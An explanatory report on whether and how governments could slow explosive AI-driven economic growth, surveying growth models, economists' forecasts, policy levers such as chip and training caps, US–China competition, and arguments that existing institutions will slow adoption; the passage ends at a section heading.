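# Regulating an economy undergoing rapid AI-driven growth: policy instruments and democratic legitimacy

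## What rapid AI-driven growth is and where a government could slow it

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Some economists and AI researchers think this could happen if AI and robots came to do most of the work that people do now. Others expect AI to add at most one or two percentage points to annual growth. World output has never grown by 30% a year, so everything written about explosive growth is based on models, scenarios and comparisons with earlier economic change. Governments would have to tax and regulate an economy that changed far faster than any they have dealt with, which raises the questions of whether they could slow it, how, and with whose consent. Proposals include taxes on robots and AI use, caps on computing power and bans on new data centres.

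### Growth rates and doubling times

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double when it grows at a steady rate. For a yearly growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after four years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.08 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.22 |
| 15% | 5 years | 1.75 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.86 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

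At 2% annual growth, an economy is 8% larger at the end of a government's four-year term. At 30% it would be 2.9 times as large, and at 100% sixteen times. Growth of 30% a year is about 2.2% a month, so output would rise as much in a month as it ordinarily does in a year. At that rate, if a law took two years to get from first draft to enforcement, the economy would be 1.7 times as large by the time the law was enforced.

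### Why AI could speed growth up

The supply of labour normally limits how fast an economy can grow, because a country can use its savings to build more machines but not to add workers. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes labour as probably the only major input that an economy cannot expand in line with its own growth.

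A formula shows what changes when machines can do the workers' part. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, writes output as

Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ω L_AI)]^(1−α)

Here K is physical capital, A the level of technology, L_H the number of human workers and L_AI the number of AI agents, meaning systems that do a job without human supervision. One agent does the work of ω people, and α, the weight of capital, is 0.35. Without agents, doubling physical capital raises output by only 27%, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. If the economy can also build agents by buying computing hardware, then once agents greatly outnumber people, doubling capital and agents together doubles output. The larger output pays for the next doubling, so growth no longer depends on having more human workers.

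Growth speeds up further if agents also do the research that improves technology, because A rises as the inputs do. Doubling the inputs then more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale, and each round of reinvestment takes less time than the one before. An intelligence explosion is a version of this loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, causing a rapid rise in AI capability.

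Software alone cannot do physical work such as laying bricks or mining copper. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages in the physical half of the loop. First, AI systems direct human workers, watching them through cameras and giving each person instructions. Better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce might together produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Robots then take over the manual work, including making more robots. Factories reproduce collectively, each making parts for the others' machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the last stage, the building is done by very small machines, which can reproduce faster than large ones.

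The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-reproducing factories might double it in about a year, using today's physical technology but unlimited AI brainpower to organise production. They expect growth to speed up as costs fall with experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the stock. If it doubled after every three, the first three doublings of the stock would take three years in total, the next three eighteen months and the next three nine months. The stock would then grow 32-fold over a four-year term of government.

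The evidence for these numbers is weak. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, found no trustworthy data on how fast robot costs fall with experience, and left out shortages of raw materials. Their argument about the order of events is stronger. They expect the physical acceleration to start later than the one in software, and to run more slowly at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a trained AI system at once but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots, even if it had a perfect one.

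The size of these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, such as machines replacing human labour. Sytsma's agents can replace people at everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the elasticity between different tasks at 0.5, so plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Suppose machines make three quarters of all tasks practically free, while people do the rest no more productively than before. Under the paper's production formula, output can then rise to sixteen times its old level if every worker moves into the remaining tasks, but to only four times if nobody moves.

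A bottleneck of that kind limits the size of the economy, and the growth rate depends on how quickly the economy approaches that limit. A sixteenfold rise over ten years is growth of 32% a year, but over sixty years it is less than 5%. Epoch AI says that leaving a quarter of tasks to people might be enough to prevent explosive growth, but that automation within less than a decade could produce a short burst of it even with bottlenecks. Much of the case for regulating the pace of growth depends on this difference between a fast rise and a slow one.

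### What forecasters and modellers expect

Most economists expect growth far below 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots can do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range from 1.0% to 7.0%. The AI experts' forecast was higher, at 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

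In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited delays. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, chips are scarce, and populations are ageing. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These reasons are serious but hard to reconcile with the scenario, which assumes robots that outwork people at nearly every industrial task. In growth models, that premise leads to explosive growth, and a forecast of 3.5% requires the bottlenecks to last for twenty years after such robots exist.

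Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic, present three scenarios for the United States without assigning them probabilities. By 2030, AI makes output 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would otherwise have been. In the extreme scenario, the economy is by then growing at 15% a year, labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five workers in office, professional and sales jobs is unemployed. Growth of 15% is half the rate that counts as explosive, but it is not an upper limit, because the model excludes advances in robotics and includes physical bottlenecks that slow automated research.

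Sytsma looks further ahead, to 2045, using 1,000 simulations that vary the uncertain quantities. Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI and 2.0% if AI remains a tool in human hands. With autonomous agents, the mean is 5.8% and the median 4.6%; the mean is higher because a minority of runs produce enormous growth. Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition meets no political or social resistance, so the results with agents are an upper bound on the benefits. The outcome depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can support and what share of its income society invests in that hardware. Governments can do a good deal to influence that share but little to change how many agents the hardware supports.

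Epoch AI's forecast is at the high end of the range, giving about even odds that growth reaches 30% or more this century. It acknowledges that economists have barely studied the question and that an unforeseen bottleneck may get in the way.

### Growth, adoption and jobs in late 2026

Official figures do not yet show such an acceleration. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is strong but not unusually so. Growth was 0.2% at the end of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026) and has averaged 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). AI contributes mainly through spending on data centres and software, but much of the equipment is imported, so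 it adds less to American output than the investment totals suggest.

Productivity growth has also been close to its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but by 2.4% over the full year. It has risen by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2.2%. However, workers received 52.7% of business output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Large-scale automation would lower that share, but so could other things, and the figure alone does not establish the cause.

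The US labour market is weak in an unusual way. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November while unemployment fell to 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell because people stopped looking for work, and the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. Mass displacement by machines would normally raise unemployment instead, at least at first.

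AI is still used in only a small share of the economy's work. Korinek and colleagues cite census figures showing that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. But these firms use it for few tasks, and only some of the time. The starting values in the Korinek model imply that AI was used in about 1.4% of all work in the economy in mid-2026.

Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's muted effects so far are consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the start of an extreme one. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Official statistics would also be slow to show an acceleration. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% on 25 November, eight weeks after the quarter ended. At explosive rates, the economy would have grown another 4% in those eight weeks.

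### Slowing development and slowing adoption

To slow such an economy, a government could target the development of more capable AI or its adoption by firms and households. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the share of work done with AI is the share that AI affects multiplied by the rate at which people use it there. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI affects 50% of work and adoption is 60%, so AI takes part in 30% of all work. If adoption stayed at its 2026 level of 10%, that share would fall to 5%. If capability stayed at its 2026 level instead and adoption still reached 60%, it would fall to about 8%.

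In theory, then, a government could slow growth by restraining either the development of AI or its adoption. If it restrains only development, firms will keep installing existing systems. Restraining only adoption lets laboratories keep improving their models, with AI doing more of the research, and can create an overhang, which is unused capacity that allows a sudden jump when the restriction ends.

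Between the raw materials of AI and its effects on the economy there are six places where a government could act:

1. Chips. The same specialised processors train AI systems and run them, so a limit on chips slows development and adoption together. It would have to count computing power and not money. Sytsma assumes that hardware prices fall by 15% a year, at which rate a fixed budget buys 18% more each year.

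2. Data centres. These buildings house the chips, take years to plan and build, and are hard to hide. Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030. Limits here also affect both development and adoption.

3. Training. Governments could license or forbid the largest training runs, which is a brake on development alone. Epoch AI considers such rules enforceable because the runs need so much equipment in one place. Better algorithms steadily reduce the equipment needed, which is one reason why it expects regulation to delay the acceleration and not to stop it.

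4. Use in firms. A government could tax the use of AI, bar uncertified systems from certain tasks or make it harder to replace staff. This is where adoption happens, and the regulator faces every employer in the country instead of a few laboratories.

5. Robots. Limits could fall on the machines or on the factories that make them, and the years it takes to manufacture robots in the millions would give a government some time to act. The proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, would put both robots and computing power under caps with tradable permits.

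6. Land and energy. Factories, mines and power stations all need sites and grid connections, for which governments already issue permits. Epoch AI reckons that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and the area of urban land about a hundredfold. Physical scarcity would therefore not slow the expansion for a long time, but a refusal to issue permits could do so at once.

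## The view that regulation would delay the acceleration without stopping it

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the full paper behind the Epoch AI review discussed above, argues in detail that governments could delay the acceleration but not stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulating the training and use of AI would prevent explosive growth.

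Epoch AI's summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper counts regulation among the strongest reasons to doubt that explosive growth will happen. Governments could license or forbid large training runs, and a strict reading of copyright law could cut off much of the data that AI systems need. Erdil and Besiroglu add that large, visible failures of AI systems might frighten people into acting. They allow that restrictions might be wise, but doubt that restrictions would hold across most of the world for several decades.

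### Delaying growth and spreading it out

A law that only delays a rise in output does not slow the rise once it starts. To reduce the growth rate, a government has to spread the rise over more years. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, machines do nine tenths of all tasks at almost no cost, people do the rest, and output rises a hundredfold. If the rise takes ten years, output grows 58% a year. If a law delayed the rise by five years and then lapsed, output would still grow 58% a year once the rise began. If the rise were spread over eighteen years, growth would be 29% a year, just under the threshold for explosive growth. Over forty years it would be 12% a year, and at 3% a year the rise would take about a century and a half.

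Erdil and Besiroglu found no compelling evidence that governments could have done more than delay earlier leaps in production technology, such as farming or steam power. But their test for regulation is hard to pass, because it requires keeping growth near its historical rate for several decades. A government that held growth to 12% a year would fail this test even though it had prevented explosive growth. Their argument is therefore stronger against the hope of keeping the economy roughly as it is than against a plan to reduce annual growth from 58% to 12%.

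### Why restrictions would become harder to keep

Restricting a technology costs a country more as the technology improves. Banning one that could raise output by 5% means giving up about 5% of potential income, while banning one that could raise output tenfold means giving up 90%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the gains from AI that can replace people at most work would be orders of magnitude larger than those from any other recent innovation. Gains that large would give firms strong reasons to get around a restriction and governments strong reasons to repeal it.

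If better AI gives a country a military advantage, governments also cannot be sure that their rivals will hold back, so Erdil and Besiroglu expect any international agreement to be imperfect.

Limits on AI training become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10^27 calculations for some time. At the hardware prices they use, such a run costs about $500 million. They cite estimates from computer vision that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every nine or every sixteen months. They also cite an estimate that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. If the sixteen-month figure held for ten years, algorithms would cut the cost by a factor of 180 and hardware by a factor of 16. A company could then train an equally capable system for about $170,000,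 or for about $3,000 if the nine-month figure held instead.

These rates are uncertain and may not last. If hardware prices fell by 15% a year, as Sytsma assumes, computing would become five times cheaper in a decade instead of sixteen. Even so, thousands of organisations would be able to afford to train a system that only a few companies could afford at the start of the decade. The newest and most capable systems might still need enormous data centres, so a limit could keep working for them after it had failed for older designs.

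Erdil and Besiroglu use the human brain to estimate how far training costs could fall. By the estimate they use, a brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or about 6 × 10^23 over twenty years of growing up. That is less than a thousandth of the calculations in the $500 million training run. They expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need far more than this, but see no reason why later ones should. Governments would have to monitor small computers all over the world to stop anyone from training such a system. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to tracking every human being from birth, which no state has come close to doing.

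This problem affects limits on training much more than rules about use, because a law requiring a human judge does not become harder to enforce when computing becomes cheap.

### Why they compare AI with nuclear weapons

Nuclear power is a common example of a useful technology that regulation held back. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear arms control is a better guide to what would happen with AI. Countries have reached agreements about nuclear weapons, but the agreements are imperfect and the weapons have spread anyway.

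In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, contrasts nuclear power with nuclear weapons. A country that gives up nuclear power loses fairly little, because it can get electricity in other ways at a similar price. France built enough reactors to supply much of its own electricity, but it couldn't supply the whole world, and no country would have lost the Cold War by building too few nuclear power stations. Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman expects AI to give countries some of the same military reasons to adopt it, along with economic benefits far greater than nuclear power could have provided.

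Shulman also expects leakage, where a restricted activity moves to places that do not restrict it. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which built Dubai and Abu Dhabi quickly by offering investors favourable rules. If the United States refused to allow a huge build-up of robot factories, and the Emirates could multiply their income a hundredfold by allowing it, he thinks they would go ahead. Stricter countries would then see the gains they were giving up. A few permissive countries could capture only a small part of the possible gains from nuclear power or genetically modified crops, but a permissive country with AI and robots could expand at home, then through its trading partners, and eventually at sea and in space.

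But a permissive country would need AI chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses *AI 2040: Plan A*, the proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the essay, only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all of them in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. A small state could hardly become a haven if both powers opposed it, but if either one supported it, the other could do little to stop it.

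Shulman's conclusion is milder than his examples suggest. He told 80,000 Hours that he has "reasonable hope" that the world would not go as fast as possible, and that a significant slowdown could happen if the great powers agreed on ways to limit each other's military fears. He doubts that they would hold growth back drastically, partly because voters would want the cures for fatal diseases that a little more growth could bring.

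Supporters of a slowdown can also take some encouragement from the comparison with nuclear weapons. Many countries did without their own weapons because an ally protected them, and countries might stay out of an AI race on similar terms. States also have a reason for restraint with AI that they did not have with nuclear weapons, since, as Shulman points out, no government would benefit if AI systems took control from humans.

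### Britain's bans on exporting machines and workers

From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep some of the main inventions of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people frequently smuggled out machines and blueprints, and that skilled workers left despite the law. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Britain repealed it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of the technology.

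This is the paper's only worked historical case, and it comes from a single study (Jeremy 1977). Erdil and Besiroglu do not estimate how long the bans delayed industrialisation in other countries, if they delayed it at all.

More importantly, Britain was trying to keep the machines for its own factories, not to slow its own economy. The bans failed because Britain could not stop everyone who wanted to leave, or control what people did abroad. A government that limited data centres or robots at home would be regulating firms on its own territory, where it has inspectors, courts and control of the electricity grid. So the British case is good evidence that technology spreads abroad despite bans, but it does not show that a country cannot slow its own economy.

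American controls on chip exports to China are a closer modern parallel. Advanced chips are much harder to copy than a spinning machine because so few factories can make them. A trained AI model, however, is a computer file and is easy to copy. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If one country barred its firms from using the newest closed models, firms elsewhere could still use them, and its own firms could download open-weight models that are nearly as good.

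### How growth gaps between states compound

If two economies start at the same size and grow at yearly rates *g* and *h*, after *t* years the first is ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))^*t* times as large as the second. In each row of the table, the faster economy grows one and a half times as fast as the slower one.

| Faster economy | Slower economy | Ratio of sizes after 4 years | Ratio after 10 years |
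|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 150% | 100% | 2.4 | 9.3 |

At ordinary growth rates, a country can accept a third less growth than its neighbour and still be nearly as large ten years later, but at explosive rates the same choice leaves it about a ninth of its neighbour's size. The last row is an example from *Introducing Plan A*, in which the United States grows at 150% a year and China at 100%, and the United States could then easily crush China.

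The slower economy in that example would still grow about a thousandfold. Its people would have little material reason to regret the slower growth, and its government would fear the faster-growing country's army more than its standard of living. Shulman also considers military fear the most powerful force against a slowdown, and it already seems to outweigh caution. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States and China "keep racing" to develop more powerful models while voicing their own concerns about the risks.

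A temporary delay does less damage than permanently slower growth. If two economies both double every year and one starts a year late, the late one stays at half the size of the other. If it starts three years late, it stays at an eighth. If growth is itself speeding up, the same delay does more damage, because the economy that started first is already growing faster by the time the other begins.

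The arithmetic also assumes that the slower country learns nothing from the faster one, which seems inconsistent with the British case. If technology spreads as easily as it did then, a country that holds back can copy what others have invented and grow faster later. If it does not, restrictions in the countries that invent it would work better than Erdil and Besiroglu expect. A country could still both fall behind and fail to stop the technology from spreading, since designs can be copied while factories and robots stay where they are, but neither danger can be as large as it would be alone.

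### What a delay could achieve

Many supporters of a slowdown want only a delay. The AI Futures Project proposes an agreement between the United States and China under which AI far more capable than any human would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. In the meantime, the economy would still roughly double every year, a growth rate more than three times the threshold for explosive growth. Supporters of that plan could accept almost everything Erdil and Besiroglu say about regulation and still think regulation worthwhile.

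*Introducing Plan A* uses similar arguments to conclude that governments should achieve whatever they want from a slowdown within ten or twenty years. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Within a few decades, better chips and algorithms would also make a ban on dangerous AI impossible to verify.

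The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that a pause would achieve much more late in the development of AI than early, because by then there would be clear evidence of what AI could do and more political support for acting on it. A voluntary pause too early might use up the chance of a later one.

A delay could also make the eventual acceleration more abrupt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the 2040 plan, describes this risk in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Suppose countries agree to pause AI research in 2029, when they are a year away from AI that far exceeds human abilities, but keep building data centres. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, they would have so much more computing power that the last year of work might take a month. Because of this overhang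 problem, a temporary restriction on research could leave governments with less time to react than if they had done nothing.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A country with a lead can slow down for a time without losing it. If China kept its present pace, a seven-month lead would last 28 months with the United States slowing by a quarter, or 14 months with it slowing by half.

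Kokotajlo suggests a rule that might have an effect of about that size. He estimates that the leading American companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training. He would cap this share at 20% and require the rest to go to serving customers, which he thinks would slow AI progress by something like 25% to 50%. He described this as a first idea, not yet worked out in detail.

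Kokotajlo expects China to catch up only a little under such a rule, because he regards much of its progress as "parasitic" on American progress. Chinese companies can see which products succeed in the United States and build their own. They learn of research secrets that leak, and he assumes Chinese spies obtain others. They can also train their models on the output of American ones. He told 80,000 Hours that slowing American progress would therefore be the most effective way to slow China's.

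How much this helps depends on how much of an American slowdown carries over to China. If the United States halved its pace and China's pace did not change, the seven-month lead would last 14 months. It would last 28 months if half of the slowdown carried over, and almost six years if four fifths did. Kokotajlo does not estimate how much would carry over.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The documents describe widespread distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company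 Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Their warning supports Kokotajlo's view, though they had no interest in supporting it.

Sources disagree on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

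Distillation can help a country catch up, but it does little to help it overtake, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. China would need its own research to pull ahead, and it has some. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI writes software with little supervision, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The dependence is also partly mutual, since American developers build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

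Estimates of the American lead over China vary with the measure. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring of 2026, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's (The Next Web, 2026, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year. In late November, Ahmed warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

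Differences in test scores do not translate directly into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous scaling01, explains that even a gap in months looks backwards, because it measures the time since American models were as good as China's are now. The time China would need to match today's American models has to be forecast, and depends on its chips, its researchers and how much AI speeds up their work. The lead seems large enough for the United States to slow AI research on its own for a year or two, but these figures do not support doing so for decades.

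All of this concerns AI development, but economic growth also depends on adoption. If companies currently split their computing power equally between research and customers, Kokotajlo's rule would give customers 60% more. AI would become cheaper to use, so the rule might speed up economic growth for a while even as it slowed research.

A country that slowed adoption instead could not count on China to do the same. Chan told a US House committee that China's policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can. China already installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, The Next Web reports. Chinese factories would not stop installing them just because American factories had, and a lasting difference in growth rates could then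 compound as it does in the table.

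## The view that existing laws and institutions will slow growth anyway

Some economists and computer scientists think growth will stay well below 30% a year even if no government tries to slow it. They expect it to be held down by professional licences, liability law, planning permission, drug trials and the time organisations need to change how they work. If they are right, the case for new restrictions on the pace of growth is much weaker, and the bigger worry may be that existing rules keep people from getting things they want.

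### A billion little bottlenecks

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, made this case in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, published as *The Great Inflection?*. They defined explosive growth as income per person growing at least ten times as fast as its average over the past century, or roughly 20% a year, for a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI can do most or all of the tasks people do, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

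Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth. An American carmaker usually has to sell through dealers. A builder needs planning permission and often an environmental assessment. Drug companies have to run clinical trials, and lawyers, engineers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Other bottlenecks have little to do with law. Crops take a season to grow, some jobs produce no data that a machine could learn from, and people may still want human judges and live concerts. Clancy thinks none of these would prevent explosive growth alone, but that together they would. Industries that met no obstacle might grow quickly, but their products would become cheap and make up little of GDP. Growth would then depend on the industries that were still slow.

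He supports this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing something takes many tasks, all of which must be done. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the people they replace move to the rest, giving each remaining task 1% more labour. If inventing also gets harder, so that each task needs 1% more hours, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. That fits the American record of the last century, when growth hardly changed while machines took over dock work, assembly lines and calculation. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

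Besiroglu expects automation to do both. Earlier machines each replaced a small piece of production and needed expensive changes around them, while one AI system could take over many tasks at once. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly machines take over tasks from people, which licences and approvals directly affect.

The economist Samuel Hammond, who reviewed the main reports on explosive growth, reaches a similar forecast for different reasons. He expects AI to greatly speed up science, and growth with it, but only for a time, after which the economy would settle at a higher level of income. He thinks the growth models overstate the effect of adding workers, because rich countries are rich mainly due to their technology and institutions, and each additional AI worker would add less than the last. He also rejects the comparison with China, which grew by 10% to 15% a year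 from a much lower starting point.

Hammond's argument is more unsettling than Clancy's. He thinks today's institutions could not support growth of 30% a year, so in his view anyone who expects growth to overcome regulatory obstacles is also predicting, even if unintentionally, mass violations of property rights and a change of regime.

### How a small protected share of work limits output

A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much a protected share of work could matter. Suppose machines do every task in the economy at almost no cost, except for a fraction *f* that stays with people. Output then rises by a factor of

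f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The factor is the product of two gains. The automated tasks become almost free, which multiplies output by f^(1/ρ). Workers and other resources then move into the tasks that remain, which multiplies it again by 1/f.

The hundredfold rise in the earlier example assumes that *f* is 10% and σ is 1/2, so ρ is −1 and each gain is tenfold. If people keep 25% of tasks and σ is 1/3, then ρ is −2. Free machine work doubles output and moving resources multiplies it by another four, so output rises eightfold in total. That is growth of 23% a year over ten years, or 11% a year over twenty.

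| Tasks left to people | σ | Rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 20 years | Rise in output if nobody can change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 10-fold |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32-fold | 41% | 19% | 3-fold |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16-fold | 32% | 15% | 4-fold |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 23% | 11% | 2-fold |

The last column is particularly relevant to licensing, because requiring a licence to practise medicine excludes both machines and the accountants who lose their jobs to them. If displaced workers could not enter the protected occupations at all, the eightfold rise would shrink to a doubling, or 7% a year over ten years. Restrictions on which people may enter a profession could then slow growth as much as restrictions on machines.

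The formula also gives the share of tasks that rules would have to reserve for people. With σ at 1/2 and a ten-year transition, keeping average growth below 30% a year would require reserving about 27% of tasks. Over twenty years, 7% would be enough. Holding growth to 5% a year for ten years would require reserving 78%. About a fifth of American workers hold a government licence, though the law reserves only part of what they do to licence holders. Ordinary rules might therefore prevent explosive growth but fall far short of preventing very fast growth.

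These numbers all depend on strong assumptions. The formula treats every task as equally important, holds technology constant and keeps the protected share fixed. It also assumes an almost unlimited supply of machine work. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with every task automated. Holding technology constant, however, could make the estimates too low, because it leaves out any contribution AI makes to research.

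The result depends most on how easily capital replaces labour (the elasticity of substitution), which nobody has measured for an economy like this. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both numbers in the eightfold case unfavourable to explosive growth. They cite US estimates of the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. If people still do a quarter of tasks, output rises 12-fold at 0.45 and more than 40,000-fold at 0.87, which is too high to be a practical limit on growth.

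### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of the view that institutions set the pace is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

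Safety is one reason, according to Prospect magazine's account of the essay. Software for predicting sepsis has often failed on hospital wards, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. Narayanan and Kapoor added another reason in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Earlier software has already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. People learn new tools slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforming an institution may take decades or never happen. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

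Legal work is their most detailed example. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) describes three obstacles that can keep a capable AI lawyer from getting clients a cheaper result: professional rules, the contest between the two sides, and the speed of human judges and lawyers.

American states forbid unlicensed people from practising law, but how these rules apply to AI is unclear. LegalZoom, a company that automates simple legal documents, faced suits in Missouri in 2011, North Carolina by 2015, California in 2017 and New Jersey in 2024. It paid compensation in Missouri and changed its business. Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which keeps out investors who might build large, efficient firms. One survey that Curl and colleagues cite found that lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour but collected payment for only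 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day.

Competition between the parties to a lawsuit is a different kind of obstacle. If AI lets both sides write twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the clients pay for more work. When documents became digital, lawyers could search them faster but also had far more of them to request from each other. Among the Fortune 200, the largest American companies, average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on what digitisation caused is thin. The extra work may not hold down measured growth, because statisticians count it as output even if the clients are no better off.

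Human judges are a firmer limit, because a court that receives ten times as many filings still has to read them. Judges can take longer or hand more of the reading to assistants, and Curl and colleagues expect some of each.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given in July, Narayanan (2026) said that his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. Even then, he doubts that any success in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in their earlier newsletter that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. The concession is large because most forecasts of explosive growth include AI doing the research that improves AI.

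Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also do not want to keep every obstacle to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace, but they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know how to make trials faster. Their forecast of slow change partly assumes that such reforms will be difficult, and it would become less accurate if the reforms succeeded.

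### How slowly people have taken up AI

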